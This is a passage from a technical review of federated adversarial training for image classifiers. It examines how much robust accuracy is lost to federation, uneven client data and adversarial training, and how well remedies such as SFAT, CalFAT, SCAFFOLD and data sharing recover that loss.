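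Other ways of reducing clients' computation did worse. In FedRolex, each weak client trains a slice of every layer and the server combines the slices. With adversarial training in the balanced CIFAR-10 setting, FedRolex reached 67.14% natural and 54.13% PGD-20 accuracy. This is almost the same as training the small network, so using slices of a larger network brought little benefit.

Splitting the network also helps in vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different features of the same people or objects, such as a bank and a shop with the same customers. Each PGD step then has to pass through several parties. In *Accelerated Vertical Federated Adversarial Learning through Decoupling Layer-Wise Dependencies*, Man, Bai and colleagues reduce the dependence between layers and report training about 3 to 10 times faster with competitive robustness.

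### Fine-tuning pre-trained models

Since 2025, some researchers have avoided training from scratch. Lorica starts from a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. Its clients send only small added matrices and keep their own final layers. Qi and colleagues personalise the models in two further ways. The server groups clients with similar matrices, and each client trains towards a blend of its group's average and the overall average. After the federated rounds, each client also trains a few chosen layers on its own ordinary images, to recover natural accuracy with little loss of robustness.

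Qi and colleagues measured memory and time on real hardware, including the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in self-driving cars. For the mid-sized ViT-B, Lorica reduced memory from 4.86 to 2.73 GB, time per epoch on the Orin from 1,130 to 800 seconds, and upload time from 13.8 to 0.7 seconds. Upload time fell the most because clients send few numbers. Training time fell by only 29%, probably because every PGD step still has to pass through the whole frozen network. Even the smallest model needs 0.63 GB, ten times what the weakest clients in *FedProphet* have, so Lorica suits cars better than cheap sensors.

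Fewer PGD steps would cut the work further:

| PGD steps in training | Pairs of passes per training step | Natural | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 61.54% | 50.66% |
| 5 | 6 | 61.83% | 54.59% |
| 10 | 11 | 60.83% | 57.52% |
| 15 | 16 | 57.37% | 59.12% |

Cutting the steps from ten to five nearly halves the number of passes and lowers robust accuracy by 2.93 points, which would be a reasonable trade for many devices.

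With the default ten steps and 15 clients, Lorica reached 60.83% natural accuracy and 57.52% PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.56% and 44.94% for DBFAT. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, Lorica reached 81.54% and 73.92%. Its lead over the baselines is large, but the robust figures are doubtful. Plain adversarial training with FedAvg scored 39.25% on natural images and 42.50% under PGD, and on CIFAR-100 it scored 12.45% and 25.27%. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy, so the natural and PGD figures may not measure the same thing.

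The default data split was also nearly even. Qi and colleagues used a Dirichlet parameter of 10, at which two random images of the same class belong to the same client 7.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a perfectly even split. They also tested more uneven splits and report that every method lost accuracy but Lorica stayed ahead.

### One shared model or one for each client

Lorica and FedRBN both give each client its own model, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those for a single shared model. In *FADE*, Tang and colleagues ran full federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of model. The shared model reached 64.73% natural and 33.27% robust accuracy, while personalised batch normalisation gave 81.71% and 57.28%.

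Tang and colleagues warn that the two sets of results aren't comparable, because they divide the test images differently. Under label skew, a client whose images are mostly cats and trucks needs a model that separates cats from trucks, which is easier than separating all ten classes. Such a model may suit the client, but it could fail badly if the client starts to receive images from other classes, and an attacker could choose images from the classes it recognises least well. To measure the federated gap for personalised models, a study would have to test a centrally trained model on the same client-by-client test sets, and none of these studies reports that comparison.

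## Whether the loss comes from federation, uneven data or adversarial training

Accuracy should fall under different conditions depending on the cause. If long local training causes the loss, averaging the clients' models more often should reduce it. If unbalanced classes cause it, ordinary federated training on the same clients should also lose accuracy. If adversarial examples magnify the differences between clients, uneven data should reduce accuracy more with adversarial training than without it. Weak devices are a separate issue, because clients in almost all the experiments below had enough computing power for adversarial training.

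Six training runs of one network can separate these possibilities: ordinary and adversarial training, each on pooled data, on data split evenly among the clients (IID), and on data split unevenly (non-IID). The federated gap G then has two parts, one from federation alone and one from uneven data:

$$G=(A_{\text{centralised}}-A_{\text{IID}})+(A_{\text{IID}}-A_{\text{non-IID}})$$

Subtracting the uneven-data loss under ordinary training from the same loss under adversarial training gives the extra penalty P:

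$$P=(A_{\text{IID}}-A_{\text{non-IID}})_{\text{adversarial}}-(A_{\text{IID}}-A_{\text{non-IID}})_{\text{ordinary}}$$

If P is positive, adversarial training makes uneven data more harmful. Neither G nor P includes the accuracy lost to adversarial training on pooled data.

### Evenly split data

On evenly split data, the federated adversarial training of Shah and colleagues came within half a point of the accuracy of centralised training. Ordinary training lost slightly more when federated, between 0.5 and 1 point, so federation alone reduced accuracy very little in their runs.

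Zhu and colleagues trained on both kinds of split, which allows the same division of the gap on three datasets. These are their results for plain federated adversarial training with FedAvg (accuracies in per cent, losses in points):

| Dataset and test | Centralised | IID | Non-IID | Loss from federation | Loss from uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 66.47 | 69.35 | 57.45 | −2.88 | 11.90 |
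| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 34.48 | 33.96 | 29.20 | 0.52 | 4.76 |
| SVHN, natural | 92.39 | 93.52 | 91.24 | −1.13 | 2.28 |
| SVHN, AutoAttack | 70.93 | 70.08 | 66.54 | 0.85 | 3.54 |
| CIFAR-100, natural | 35.81 | 32.65 | 35.19 | 3.16 | −2.54 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 15.42 | 12.99 | 12.22 | 2.43 | 0.77 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, nearly all of the loss comes from uneven data. Zhu and colleagues remark that federated adversarial training beats centralised training on IID data, and suggest that dividing the work among clients helps it reach a more robust solution. With FedAvg on these two datasets, however, the federated model did better only on natural images and under the one-step FGSM attack. On CIFAR-10 it was less accurate than the centralised model under PGD-20 (37.43% against 38.18%), CW and AutoAttack. This is a trade-off between accuracy on natural images and accuracy under strong attacks,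 which training against a slightly weaker attack would also produce.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, most of the loss in AutoAttack accuracy comes from federation, and the model trained on uneven data was more accurate on natural images than the one trained on even data. These runs used a larger network, ResNet-18, and 20 clients with 2,500 images each, or about 25 per class. With three local epochs and batches of 128, each client took about 60 steps per round, or 6,000 over 100 rounds. A centralised run takes that many steps in about 15 passes over the data, so the federated model may not have finished training. The skew may also have been milder than in the CIFAR-10 runs. If Zhu and colleagues kept the setting of s = 2, each client held 62% of all the images in its own five classes, compared with 92% for its own two classes in the CIFAR-10 runs.

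Results with a different federated algorithm support the idea that the CIFAR-100 loss has more to do with optimisation than with federation itself. With SCAFFOLD instead of FedAvg, plain adversarial training on IID data reached 43.80% natural accuracy and 17.20% under AutoAttack, which were 7.99 and 1.78 points higher than the centralised model. On uneven data it reached 39.96% and 15.37%, leaving it 0.05 points below the centralised model under AutoAttack. However, the centralised model was probably not as well tuned as it could have been, since its natural accuracy was eight points lower than that of a federated model, and a weak baseline makes every federated gap look smaller.

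The 2020 runs of Zizzo and colleagues, also on evenly split data, had gaps in robust accuracy of about 2 to 11 points, although their clients averaged after every batch. The CIFAR-10 clients of Zhu and colleagues took 3,130 steps between averages. If local training caused the accuracy loss on even data, the 2020 runs should have had the smallest gaps. Too few updates or the Adam optimiser probably reduced their accuracy more.

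### Comparing models at the same natural accuracy

Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, concluded that federated models are more robust than centralised ones when both are equally accurate on ordinary images. They first compared the two kinds of model under a PGD attack with full access to the weights. They then tested the paper's main subject, an attack in which clients behave honestly during training and later use their own data to build adversarial examples.

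They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They trained a small convolutional network (CNN) and the much larger ResNet-50, and repeated the ResNet-50 test on ImageNet200, a 200-class selection from ImageNet. The attack took ten steps, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet200. Each model appears twice in the results, once after a full training run and once at the point where its natural accuracy reached a chosen level. For adversarially trained models this was about 80% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 72% for the CNN and 50% on ImageNet200 (natural / robust, in per cent):

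| Adversarially trained model | Centralised, stopped early | Federated, stopped early | Centralised, full run | Federated, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 81.23 / 23.27 | 80.05 / 36.44 | 89.46 / 46.09 | 81.05 / 39.11 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 73.15 / 20.89 | 72.85 / 25.50 | 76.78 / 28.92 | 72.87 / 24.35 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet200 | 50.04 / 31.20 | 50.18 / 38.31 | 55.59 / 32.84 | 54.92 / 41.13 |

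At matched natural accuracy, the federated models lead by 13.17, 4.61 and 7.11 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, this lead comes largely from stopping training early. When the centralised ResNet-50 first reached 81% natural accuracy, its robust accuracy was 23.27%, and further training raised it to 46.09%. The federated ResNet-50 gained only 2.67 points of robust accuracy after reaching 80% natural accuracy. After full runs, the centralised models led on CIFAR-10 by 6.98 points with ResNet-50 and 4.57 with the CNN.

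The early stopping that Rice and colleagues recommended keeps the model from the epoch with the best robust accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues kept the one whose natural accuracy had reached the threshold. To compare robustness at 81% natural accuracy, it would make more sense to train the centralised model fully with a loss that favours robustness, such as TRADES with a stronger penalty. The centralised ResNet-50's natural accuracy is about eight points above 81%, so if it were trained to trade those points for robustness, its robust accuracy would probably be higher than 46.09%.

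ImageNet200 is better evidence for their conclusion. The fully trained models there have nearly the same natural accuracy (55.59% and 54.92%), and the federated one is 8.29 points more accurate under attack. Robust overfitting in the centralised model could explain this gap. Rice and colleagues found such overfitting to be severe on ImageNet, and the centralised model gained only 1.64 points between the early stop and the end of training, so it may have peaked in between. The centralised runs also used different optimiser settings (momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01) from the federated clients (no momentum and a learning rate of 0.1). The comparison has no AutoAttack results.

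Li and colleagues think that averaging makes federated models more robust. They prove that averaging the predictions of n models trained on different samples reduces the part of the expected error due to differences between the models to 1/n of its size. But FedAvg averages the models' weights, not their predictions, so the theorem describes an ensemble rather than the model that a federated server produces. If averaging gave strong protection, the fully trained federated models should also have been ahead on CIFAR-10.

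The full runs also make it possible to measure the loss from federation alone, with and without adversarial training. These are the centralised accuracies minus the federated ones, in points:

| Network and dataset | Natural, ordinary training | Natural, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 8.41 | 6.98 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 5.58 | 3.91 | 4.57 |
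| ResNet-50, ImageNet200 | 5.20 | 0.67 | −8.29 |

Federation now lowers accuracy even on evenly split data. Adversarial training increased the loss of natural accuracy with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but reduced it in the other two cases, so there is no sign that it consistently makes the loss larger. The amount of training doesn't explain the ResNet-50 loss on CIFAR-10. Ten clients, each training on 500 images for five local epochs per round, make about 200 passes over the data in 400 rounds, the same as the centralised run. The CNN's federated run made only about 60 passes, but its natural accuracy had stopped rising.

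Zhang and colleagues, who used 100 clients in their main experiments, also found that ordinary federated training was less accurate than centralised training on all six of their datasets. It reached 85.81% against 94.26% on CIFAR-10, and 99.01% against 99.42% on MNIST. Small clients seem more likely than partial participation to explain such losses. When Zhu and colleagues let 4 of 20 clients take part in each round on SVHN, plain adversarial training lost only 0.69 points of PGD-20 accuracy.

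Uneven data can protect a model against an attacker who doesn't have its weights. Li and colleagues built adversarial examples on a centralised ResNet-50 and tested them on other models, with no adversarial training for any of the models. The examples fooled a second centralised model 91.48% of the time and a federated one 71.94% of the time. They generally worked less well as the clients' data became more uneven, though this relation was clear for ResNet-50 (a rank correlation of 0.59 with the Dirichlet parameter, which is lower for more uneven data) and absent for the CNN (0.07). A model trained on uneven data probably differs more from the attacker's copy, so examples built on that copy are less likely to fool it, but this doesn't help against PGD on the model itself.

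### Uneven data with and without adversarial training

Shah and colleagues ran all six kinds of training on each of their networks. Their ordinary runs, with five clients and one local epoch, gave these natural accuracies:

| Network | Centralised | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 87% | 78.5% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 90% | 86% |
| Small network, EMNIST | 87% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

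Subtracting the non-IID column from the IID one, and doing the same for the adversarially trained models, gives the loss from uneven data in points:

| Network | Natural, ordinary training | Natural, adversarial training | Extra penalty P | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 8.5 | 7.5 | −1 | 6 |
| VGG-9 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| EMNIST network | 4 | 0 | −4 | 14 |

Adversarial training made uneven data more harmful to natural accuracy on VGG-9 but less harmful on the other two networks, so these results only weakly support a special penalty. Shah and colleagues wrote that both accuracies drop much more when adversarial training moves from IID to non-IID data. That is true of robust accuracy but not of natural accuracy, for which the three values of P average slightly below zero.

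The answer for VGG-9 also depends on how one measures the loss. Relative to its starting value, accuracy fell more under adversarial training (8.7%) than under ordinary training (4.4%). But errors grew by a larger percentage under ordinary training, rising 40% from 10 to 14 per 100 images, compared with a 26% rise from 25 to 31.5 under adversarial training. Both measures are valid, so these results don't convincingly show that adversarial training does worse.

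On pooled data, adversarial training lowered the EMNIST network's natural accuracy from 87% to 84.5%, but on uneven data it raised natural accuracy from 82.5% to 84%. This may be because adversarial images act as extra training data for clients with few examples of most classes. Shah and colleagues shifted and flipped the training images for VGG-9 but not for the other two networks, and VGG-9 is the only one with a positive P. Three networks are too few to tell whether this is a coincidence.

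Robust accuracy fell on all three networks, by 14%, 18% and 19% of its starting value, a larger proportion than any of the losses in natural accuracy. These losses don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because ordinary training gives no comparable loss to subtract. The ordinarily trained models had 0% robust accuracy on every split, so uneven data could not lower it further. Robust classification is also a harder task, and uneven data might reduce accuracy by a similar proportion in any model that starts at 42%, whether or not it trains on adversarial examples.

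The subtraction is also imprecise, because Shah and colleagues rounded the accuracies to roughly the nearest half point and their table has no error bars. A one-point difference in P could easily be noise, though four points would be harder to dismiss. Adversarial training on uneven data also converged much more slowly than ordinary training, so a study that gave both the same number of rounds would have found a larger penalty.

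The choice of adversarial loss can change the result more than any of this. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, uneven data reduced natural accuracy far less with TRADES than with PGD training.

### Reweighting and the late fall in robustness

Zhu and colleagues propose a reweighting method that favours the clients with the lowest loss. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, it raised robust accuracy in adversarial training but lowered natural accuracy in ordinary training, under both FedAvg and FedProx. They conclude that the method corrects a problem that only the attack creates.

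This is good evidence that ordinary and adversarial federated training behave differently. It is weaker evidence that the difference lies in uneven data, because the same reweighting also helps when the data are even. On CIFAR-10, with five clients and FedAvg, it gave these gains over plain federated adversarial training, in points:

| Data | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-IID | 5.99 | 4.59 | 3.16 |
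| IID | −1.92 | 5.35 | 2.24 |

When every client holds a random sample of the whole dataset, about 70% of the AutoAttack gain remains, and the PGD-20 gain is larger than on uneven data. Only the gain in natural accuracy disappears. If the method worked by limiting differences that arise from uneven classes, it should help much less on even data.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that even IID clients may overfit to their adversarial examples in different directions, so their models diverge. They support this with research on networks that start from independent random weights. But FedAvg clients start every round from the same weights, so their models would have to diverge within the round's ten local epochs. That is possible, but then robust overfitting would be causing the differences between clients.

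Robust overfitting could also explain the late fall in robust accuracy, but it should affect accuracy on the clients' training images differently from drift. If the model overfits, that accuracy should stay high while accuracy on new images falls, whereas with drift alone, averaging should reduce both.

Zhu and colleagues have some data on this from SVHN, where they held back part of each client's images. Averaged over the five clients, plain adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 84.0% on training images and 67.3% on held-back images, a difference of 16.7 points. Reweighting left accuracy on training images almost unchanged at 84.1% and raised it slightly on held-back images, to 68.2%, as would be expected if it reduced overfitting. The gap shows that the model was overfitting, but these are single figures per client and don't track change over time, so they can't show whether overfitting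 caused the late fall.

The gap between federated and centralised training also depends on which checkpoints are compared. Suppose the 5.60-point PGD-20 gap on uneven CIFAR-10 data is between the best models. If the federated model then lost 13.06 points by the end of training and the centralised one lost the 8.2 that Rice and colleagues measured, the final gap would be about 10.5 points.

### Adversarial training on label-sorted quantum clients

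El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues (2025), in *RobQFL*, found a case in which uneven data removed all the benefit of adversarial training. They simulated 15 clients training a quantum neural network, a small circuit of quantum gates with adjustable settings. The circuit had four qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and classified MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images from three of the ten classes, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. For the uneven split, they sorted the images by label, so most clients held images almost entirely from one class.

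The clients trained together for 50 rounds on ordinary images. Then a chosen share of them, from none to all, did adversarial training for another 30 rounds, attacking half of the images in each batch. El Maouaki and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over attack limits from 0 to 0.5. On evenly split MNIST, this average rose from 13.6% when no client trained adversarially to 16.3% when all did with an attack limit of 0.1. The averages are low because every model's accuracy collapsed at limits of 0.2 and above.

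On the sorted data, the model without adversarial training was consistently the best. On Fashion-MNIST, under attacks of 0.05 to 0.1, its accuracy was 21%, while the models with adversarial training reached between 1% and 12%. Averaged over the attack limits and the shares of clients, accuracy on MNIST was 7.7% with sorted data and 15.1% with even data. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 6.2% with sorted data and 15.4% with even data.

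This looks like a strong interaction between uneven data and adversarial training, but much of the fall on MNIST probably comes from uneven data alone. The accuracy curves for different shares of clients lay close together on the sorted data, so the model without adversarial training must have averaged around 8%, about two fifths below its 13.6% on even data. Random guessing among three classes would give about 33%, so both the 21% and the 1% to 12% belong to models that the attack had already defeated. Comparing them is therefore weak evidence of how adversarial training would perform in a network that can learn to resist the attack.

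El Maouaki and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that clients with different classes send conflicting updates that cancel when the server averages them, and that adversarial training strengthens the conflict. This is close to the view that adversarial examples magnify clients' differences, but the team didn't measure the updates. With ordinary training, the centralised circuit scored 80.6% on unaltered images and the federated circuit scored 79.5%. Under an attack of 0.1, they scored 32.9% and 24.7%. The federated model was therefore less robust at nearly the same natural accuracy, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

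### Generalisation and convergence theory

Most of the theory concerns generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. A common way to bound this error is to measure stability, which is how much the final model's loss on one client's training image changes after replacing that image and retraining. If the loss barely changes, the model can't have memorised the image, and its generalisation error must be small.

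*Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability* (2023) applies this approach to ordinary federated training with FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD. The bounds grow as the clients' data differ more. When the data are IID and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the FedAvg bound matches the known result for centralised training. Under those conditions federation alone doesn't worsen generalisation, which agrees with the IID runs of Shah and colleagues, although deep networks don't have convex losses.

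Ding and colleagues extended the approach to federated adversarial training. Because the usual proofs need a smooth loss, they analysed three ways of smoothing the adversarial one. With the first, which works with the approximate smoothness of the worst-case loss, the bound on generalisation error grows like

$$\rho\,T\log T+\frac{T\sqrt{\Delta\log T}}{m\,n_{\min}}+\frac{(\rho+1)\,D_{\max}\,T\log T}{m\,n_{\min}}$$

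Here ρ is the attack's limit, T the number of rounds, m the number of clients and $n_{\min}$ the number of images at the smallest client. Δ is how much the loss could fall from its starting value, and $D_{\max}$ measures how different the clients' data are.

The three terms correspond roughly to the three sources of loss. The first comes from the attack alone. It doesn't depend on the number of clients or the differences between them, so it would remain if one client held all the data. The second depends on how training converges. The third comes from uneven data and grows with the attack through the factor (ρ + 1), as the view of Zhu and colleagues would predict. If ρ is zero, the first term vanishes and the third is the ordinary loss from uneven data.

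The sizes of the terms instead suggest that the largest part of the error comes from adversarial training itself and grows with the number of rounds, as robust overfitting does in centralised training. With ρ = 8/255, the factor (ρ + 1) is 1.03, so the attack increases the error from uneven data by 3%. With five clients and 10,000 images each, the third term is about 1,500 times smaller than the first, even when $D_{\max}$ has its largest possible value of 1. However, the formula omits constants, such as how sharply the loss responds to changes in the pixels, which could greatly alter both comparisons.

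$D_{\max}$ is also a poor measure of uneven data once there is an attack. It compares clients with each other, but also compares each client's attacked images with its original ones. It uses total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose all the values in the original images are 0 or 1, and the attack changes them to 0.1 and 0.9. The original and attacked images then have no values in common, so the distance is already 1, its maximum. Clients with identical data would have the same $D_{\max}$ as clients with completely different data. The theorem is consistent with a special penalty for uneven data, but we can't use it to separate that penalty from the effect of the attack.

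Ding and colleagues got the best bound by adding random noise to the weights, leaving an error that grows in proportion to T. A third approach relies on very wide networks. All of these are upper limits on the gap between training and test loss, and they don't predict a model's accuracy.

Convergence theory has a similar problem with its assumptions. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) analyses the convergence of federated adversarial training on radar images. Because the real objective is too complicated to analyse directly, the paper replaces it with a surrogate that is weakly convex, which limits how sharply it can curve downwards, and gradient-dominant, which means that the gradient is large wherever the loss is far from its minimum. Under gradient dominance, training can settle only at the lowest possible loss. This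 assumption rules out the outcome that worries researchers who blame drift, in which averaging leaves the global model stuck in a poor solution.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published study has everything needed to separate the three sources of loss. Shah and colleagues run both ordinary and adversarial training in centralised, IID and non-IID settings, but test only against PGD attacks. Zhu and colleagues use five tests, including AutoAttack, on three datasets, but their table of IID and non-IID results leaves out ordinary training. Li and colleagues include both kinds of training, but their comparison uses only even data and has different optimiser settings for the two sides. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023) provides a useful control by using the same attack settings for centralised, IID and non-IID training, but its uneven split is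 extreme, with one or two classes per client.

A decisive experiment would use one network, such as NIN on CIFAR-10, for all six kinds of run. Each kind should get the same number of tuning trials, including for the learning rate and the optimiser, and the same number of passes over the data, enough for the slowest run to converge. The experimenters should choose the best checkpoint using images held back from both training and testing, and report results for both that checkpoint and the last one. Five random splits would give an idea of the noise.

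It would also help to compare ordinary training with adversarial training at several attack limits, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Each of the 12 combinations of attack and data would need ten tuning trials and five final runs, or 180 training runs in total. That is manageable for a small network but a lot for a large one.

The competing explanations predict different results. If adversarial examples magnify the clients' differences, P should be positive at the best checkpoint and grow steadily as the training attack gets stronger. If robust overfitting is responsible, P should be positive only at the last checkpoint, and the centralised and IID models should also lose accuracy late in training. If unbalanced classes are the cause, a calibrated loss like that of Chen and colleagues should recover about as much natural accuracy in ordinary training as in adversarial training. Testing the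 role of long local training would require repeating the runs on uneven data with one and ten local epochs.

Robust accuracy would still lack a baseline, because ordinarily trained models score zero under the usual attack. The experiment could also test every model against a very weak attack, such as one with a limit of 0.5/255 or 1/255, at which an ordinarily trained network still classifies some images correctly. Uneven data could then lower the robust accuracy of both ordinarily and adversarially trained models, and the subtraction would work as it does for natural accuracy.

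## How much of the loss the remedies recover

Researchers usually compare a remedy with plain federated adversarial training, which shows whether the remedy helps. Measuring the remaining accuracy loss also requires comparing it with a model trained on pooled data and testing under a strong attack. Zhu and colleagues do both for SFAT, which gives more weight to clients with low adversarial loss.

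### SFAT against centralised training on CIFAR-10

Their main test has five clients with uneven classes. They also tried SCAFFOLD, the federated algorithm that corrects client drift, with and without SFAT. Subtracting each federated accuracy from the centralised one gives these gaps, in points:

| Test | Plain FAT | SFAT | SCAFFOLD | SCAFFOLD with SFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 9.02 | 3.03 | 3.66 | 2.35 |
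| FGSM | 8.24 | 2.55 | 4.07 | 1.63 |
| PGD-20 | 5.60 | 1.01 | 4.05 | 0.83 |
| CW | 6.52 | 3.05 | 4.51 | 2.26 |
| AutoAttack | 5.28 | 2.12 | 3.53 | 1.16 |

SFAT removes 82% of the gap under PGD-20, 60% under AutoAttack and 53% under CW. Testing only with PGD-20 would therefore suggest that SFAT nearly closes the gap. SCAFFOLD alone recovers more than half of the lost natural accuracy but a third of the lost AutoAttack accuracy. Using both leaves a gap of about one point under AutoAttack, the best result on this dataset.

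These gaps come from single runs, which make SFAT look better than its average. Over repeated runs, SFAT averaged 31.66% under AutoAttack, compared with 32.36% in the single run, and plain FAT averaged 29.17%. On those averages, SFAT recovers 47% of the AutoAttack gap instead of 60%. There were probably only two runs, because in nearly every column the single-run figure is one standard deviation from the average, as it must be with two results. If so, the other SFAT run scored about 30.96%, 3.52 points below the centralised model. The combination with SCAFFOLD varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points under AutoAttack, so its gap of 1.16 points is more reliable.

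Zhu and colleagues don't state whether these accuracies come from the best round or the last, but the best round is more likely. Plain FAT lost 13.06 points of robust accuracy between its best epoch and its last. If its PGD-20 accuracy of 32.58% came from the last round, the best round would have reached about 45.6%, far above the centralised model's 38.18%. If it came from the best round, the model ended training at about 19.5%. To identify the best model, a server needs labelled images held back from training. The SFAT results include no last-round accuracies, so the benefit to a server that keeps the final model is unclear.

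SFAT also recovered less with more clients. With ten clients it raised natural accuracy from 56.62% to 56.67%, which leaves a gap of 9.80 points if the network was the same. The PGD-20 gap fell from 6.94 to 4.87 points. The natural-accuracy gap was 3.74 points with 25 clients and 9.26 with 50. These runs used a milder weighting ratio than the five-client test (1.2 instead of 1.4), so some of the difference may come from tuning.

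Changing the clients' loss function shifts the accuracy gap between natural and robust accuracy. With plain averaging, TRADES is only 2.47 points below the centralised model on natural images but 8.09 points below it under CW. MART combined with SFAT is 0.72 points above the centralised model under PGD-20, but 2.37 points below it under CW and 8.06 points below it on natural images. The centralised model used ordinary adversarial training and might also have improved with MART.

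The same objection applies to SFAT, which also raises robust accuracy on IID data. There it reached 36.20% under AutoAttack, 1.72 points above the centralised model. Comparing SFAT on IID data with SFAT on uneven data separates this general improvement from the repair of damage by uneven classes:

| Test | Loss from uneven data, plain FAT (points) | Loss from uneven data, SFAT (points) |
|---|---|---|
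| Natural | 11.90 | 3.99 |
| PGD-20 | 4.85 | 5.61 |
| AutoAttack | 4.76 | 3.84 |

By this measure, SFAT recovers most of the natural accuracy lost to uneven data, but only about a fifth of the AutoAttack accuracy and none of the PGD-20 accuracy. A clean comparison would need a centralised model with an equivalent improvement, and it isn't obvious what that improvement would be, since centralised training has no clients to reweight.

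### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

On the other two datasets, the AutoAttack gaps on uneven data show a different pattern (in points, with a negative gap meaning that the federated model is better):

| Dataset | Plain FAT | SFAT | SCAFFOLD | SCAFFOLD with SFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.28 | 2.12 | 3.53 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 0.05 | −0.48 |
| SVHN | 4.39 | 2.31 | 4.28 | 3.05 |

On CIFAR-100, SFAT recovers 0.20 of the 3.20 points, while SCAFFOLD recovers almost all of them. Most of this loss also appears on IID data, so little of it comes from the uneven clients that the remedies are meant to correct for. The centralised baseline is also weak, which makes every federated result look better by comparison, and this probably explains more of the closed gap than the remedies do.

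On SVHN the order reverses, with SFAT recovering about half of the gap and SCAFFOLD almost none. Adding SCAFFOLD to SFAT makes the result 0.74 points worse. Neither remedy is reliably better, so someone choosing one for a new dataset would have to try both.

### CalFAT under stricter attacks

CalFAT beat plain FAT on CIFAR-10 by 17.73 points in natural accuracy, but its robust gain shrank from 6.33 points under FGSM to 0.44 under AutoAttack. The other datasets in the study by Chen and colleagues give similar AutoAttack results. They compared CalFAT with six other methods on each (accuracy in per cent):

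| Dataset | Plain FAT | Best other method | CalFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.47 | 22.47 (plain FAT) | 22.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.87 | 10.87 (plain FAT) | 11.49 |
| SVHN | 13.64 | 31.63 (FedGAIRAT) | 32.57 |
| ImageNet subset | 11.34 | 11.98 (MixFAT) | 12.30 |

CalFAT has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on every dataset, but its lead over the next-best method is always less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, six of the seven methods have AutoAttack accuracies between 21.33% (FedRBN) and 22.91%, while MART reaches only 14.41%. The same six methods differ much more in natural accuracy, which ranges from 46.06% to 64.69%.

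CalFAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 8.21 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, almost twice the gap for plain FAT (4.27 points). In SFAT's own test, the gap is also larger for SFAT than for plain FAT (4.81 points against 3.38). Some of both remedies' gain under PGD-20 may therefore come from making PGD less effective without making the model more robust.

The AutoAttack figures for CalFAT at other levels of skew are contradictory. Chen and colleagues report them twice, once when comparing methods and once when removing parts of CalFAT. The natural and PGD-20 accuracies agree to within 0.03 points, but the AutoAttack accuracies don't:

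| Dirichlet parameter | Plain FAT | CalFAT, comparison of methods | CalFAT, removal of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.28% | 25.66% | 20.35% |
| 0.2 | 24.92% | 26.32% | 22.96% |
| 0.3 | 23.64% | 26.84% | 23.21% |

CalFAT beats plain FAT at every level if the higher figures are right, and loses at every level if the lower ones are. The lower ones seem more plausible because they rise steadily as the classes become more even and fit the 22.91% from the main test at 0.1. At 0.05, the higher figure is also 2.11 points above CalFAT's accuracy under CW, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. But some baselines at that level have the same problem, so the error may not be confined to CalFAT.

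All the methods approach random guessing as the number of clients grows. CalFAT's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.41% with 20 clients, 13.22% with 50 and 12.51% with 100, while random guessing would give 10%. The next-best method was 0.46 to 1.09 points behind.

These results don't measure the accuracy gap between federated and centralised training, because the study includes no centralised model and no AutoAttack results for its IID runs that could serve as a substitute.

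### Sharing some of the data

The most direct remedy for clients with uneven data is to give them some data that is balanced across classes. Yue Zhao and co-authors proposed this for ordinary federated learning in 2018, and Dang and colleagues applied it to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The server sets aside 1,000 random images of each class, a fifth of the training set, as a shared pool and splits the rest unevenly among the clients. Each client also receives a fraction of the pool.

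In one test, five clients each held images from two classes and trained for 50 rounds of three local epochs. The centralised model with the same network, a modified ResNet-18, had 77.08% natural accuracy and 67.96% accuracy under FGSM, so the gaps can be worked out:

| Share of the pool each client receives | Natural | FGSM | Natural gap (points) | FGSM gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.67% | 24.54% | 50.41 | 43.42 |
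| 10% | 62.40% | 50.92% | 14.68 | 17.04 |
| 40% | 70.09% | 54.79% | 6.99 | 13.17 |
| 100% | 73.77% | 56.16% | 3.31 | 11.80 |

The first 10% of the shared pool, only 100 images of each class, gives most of the improvement. After that, natural accuracy keeps rising slowly, while robust accuracy hardly changes. Even when every client has the whole pool, the federated model is almost 12 points behind under FGSM. Like CalFAT, data sharing therefore recovers natural accuracy better than robust accuracy.

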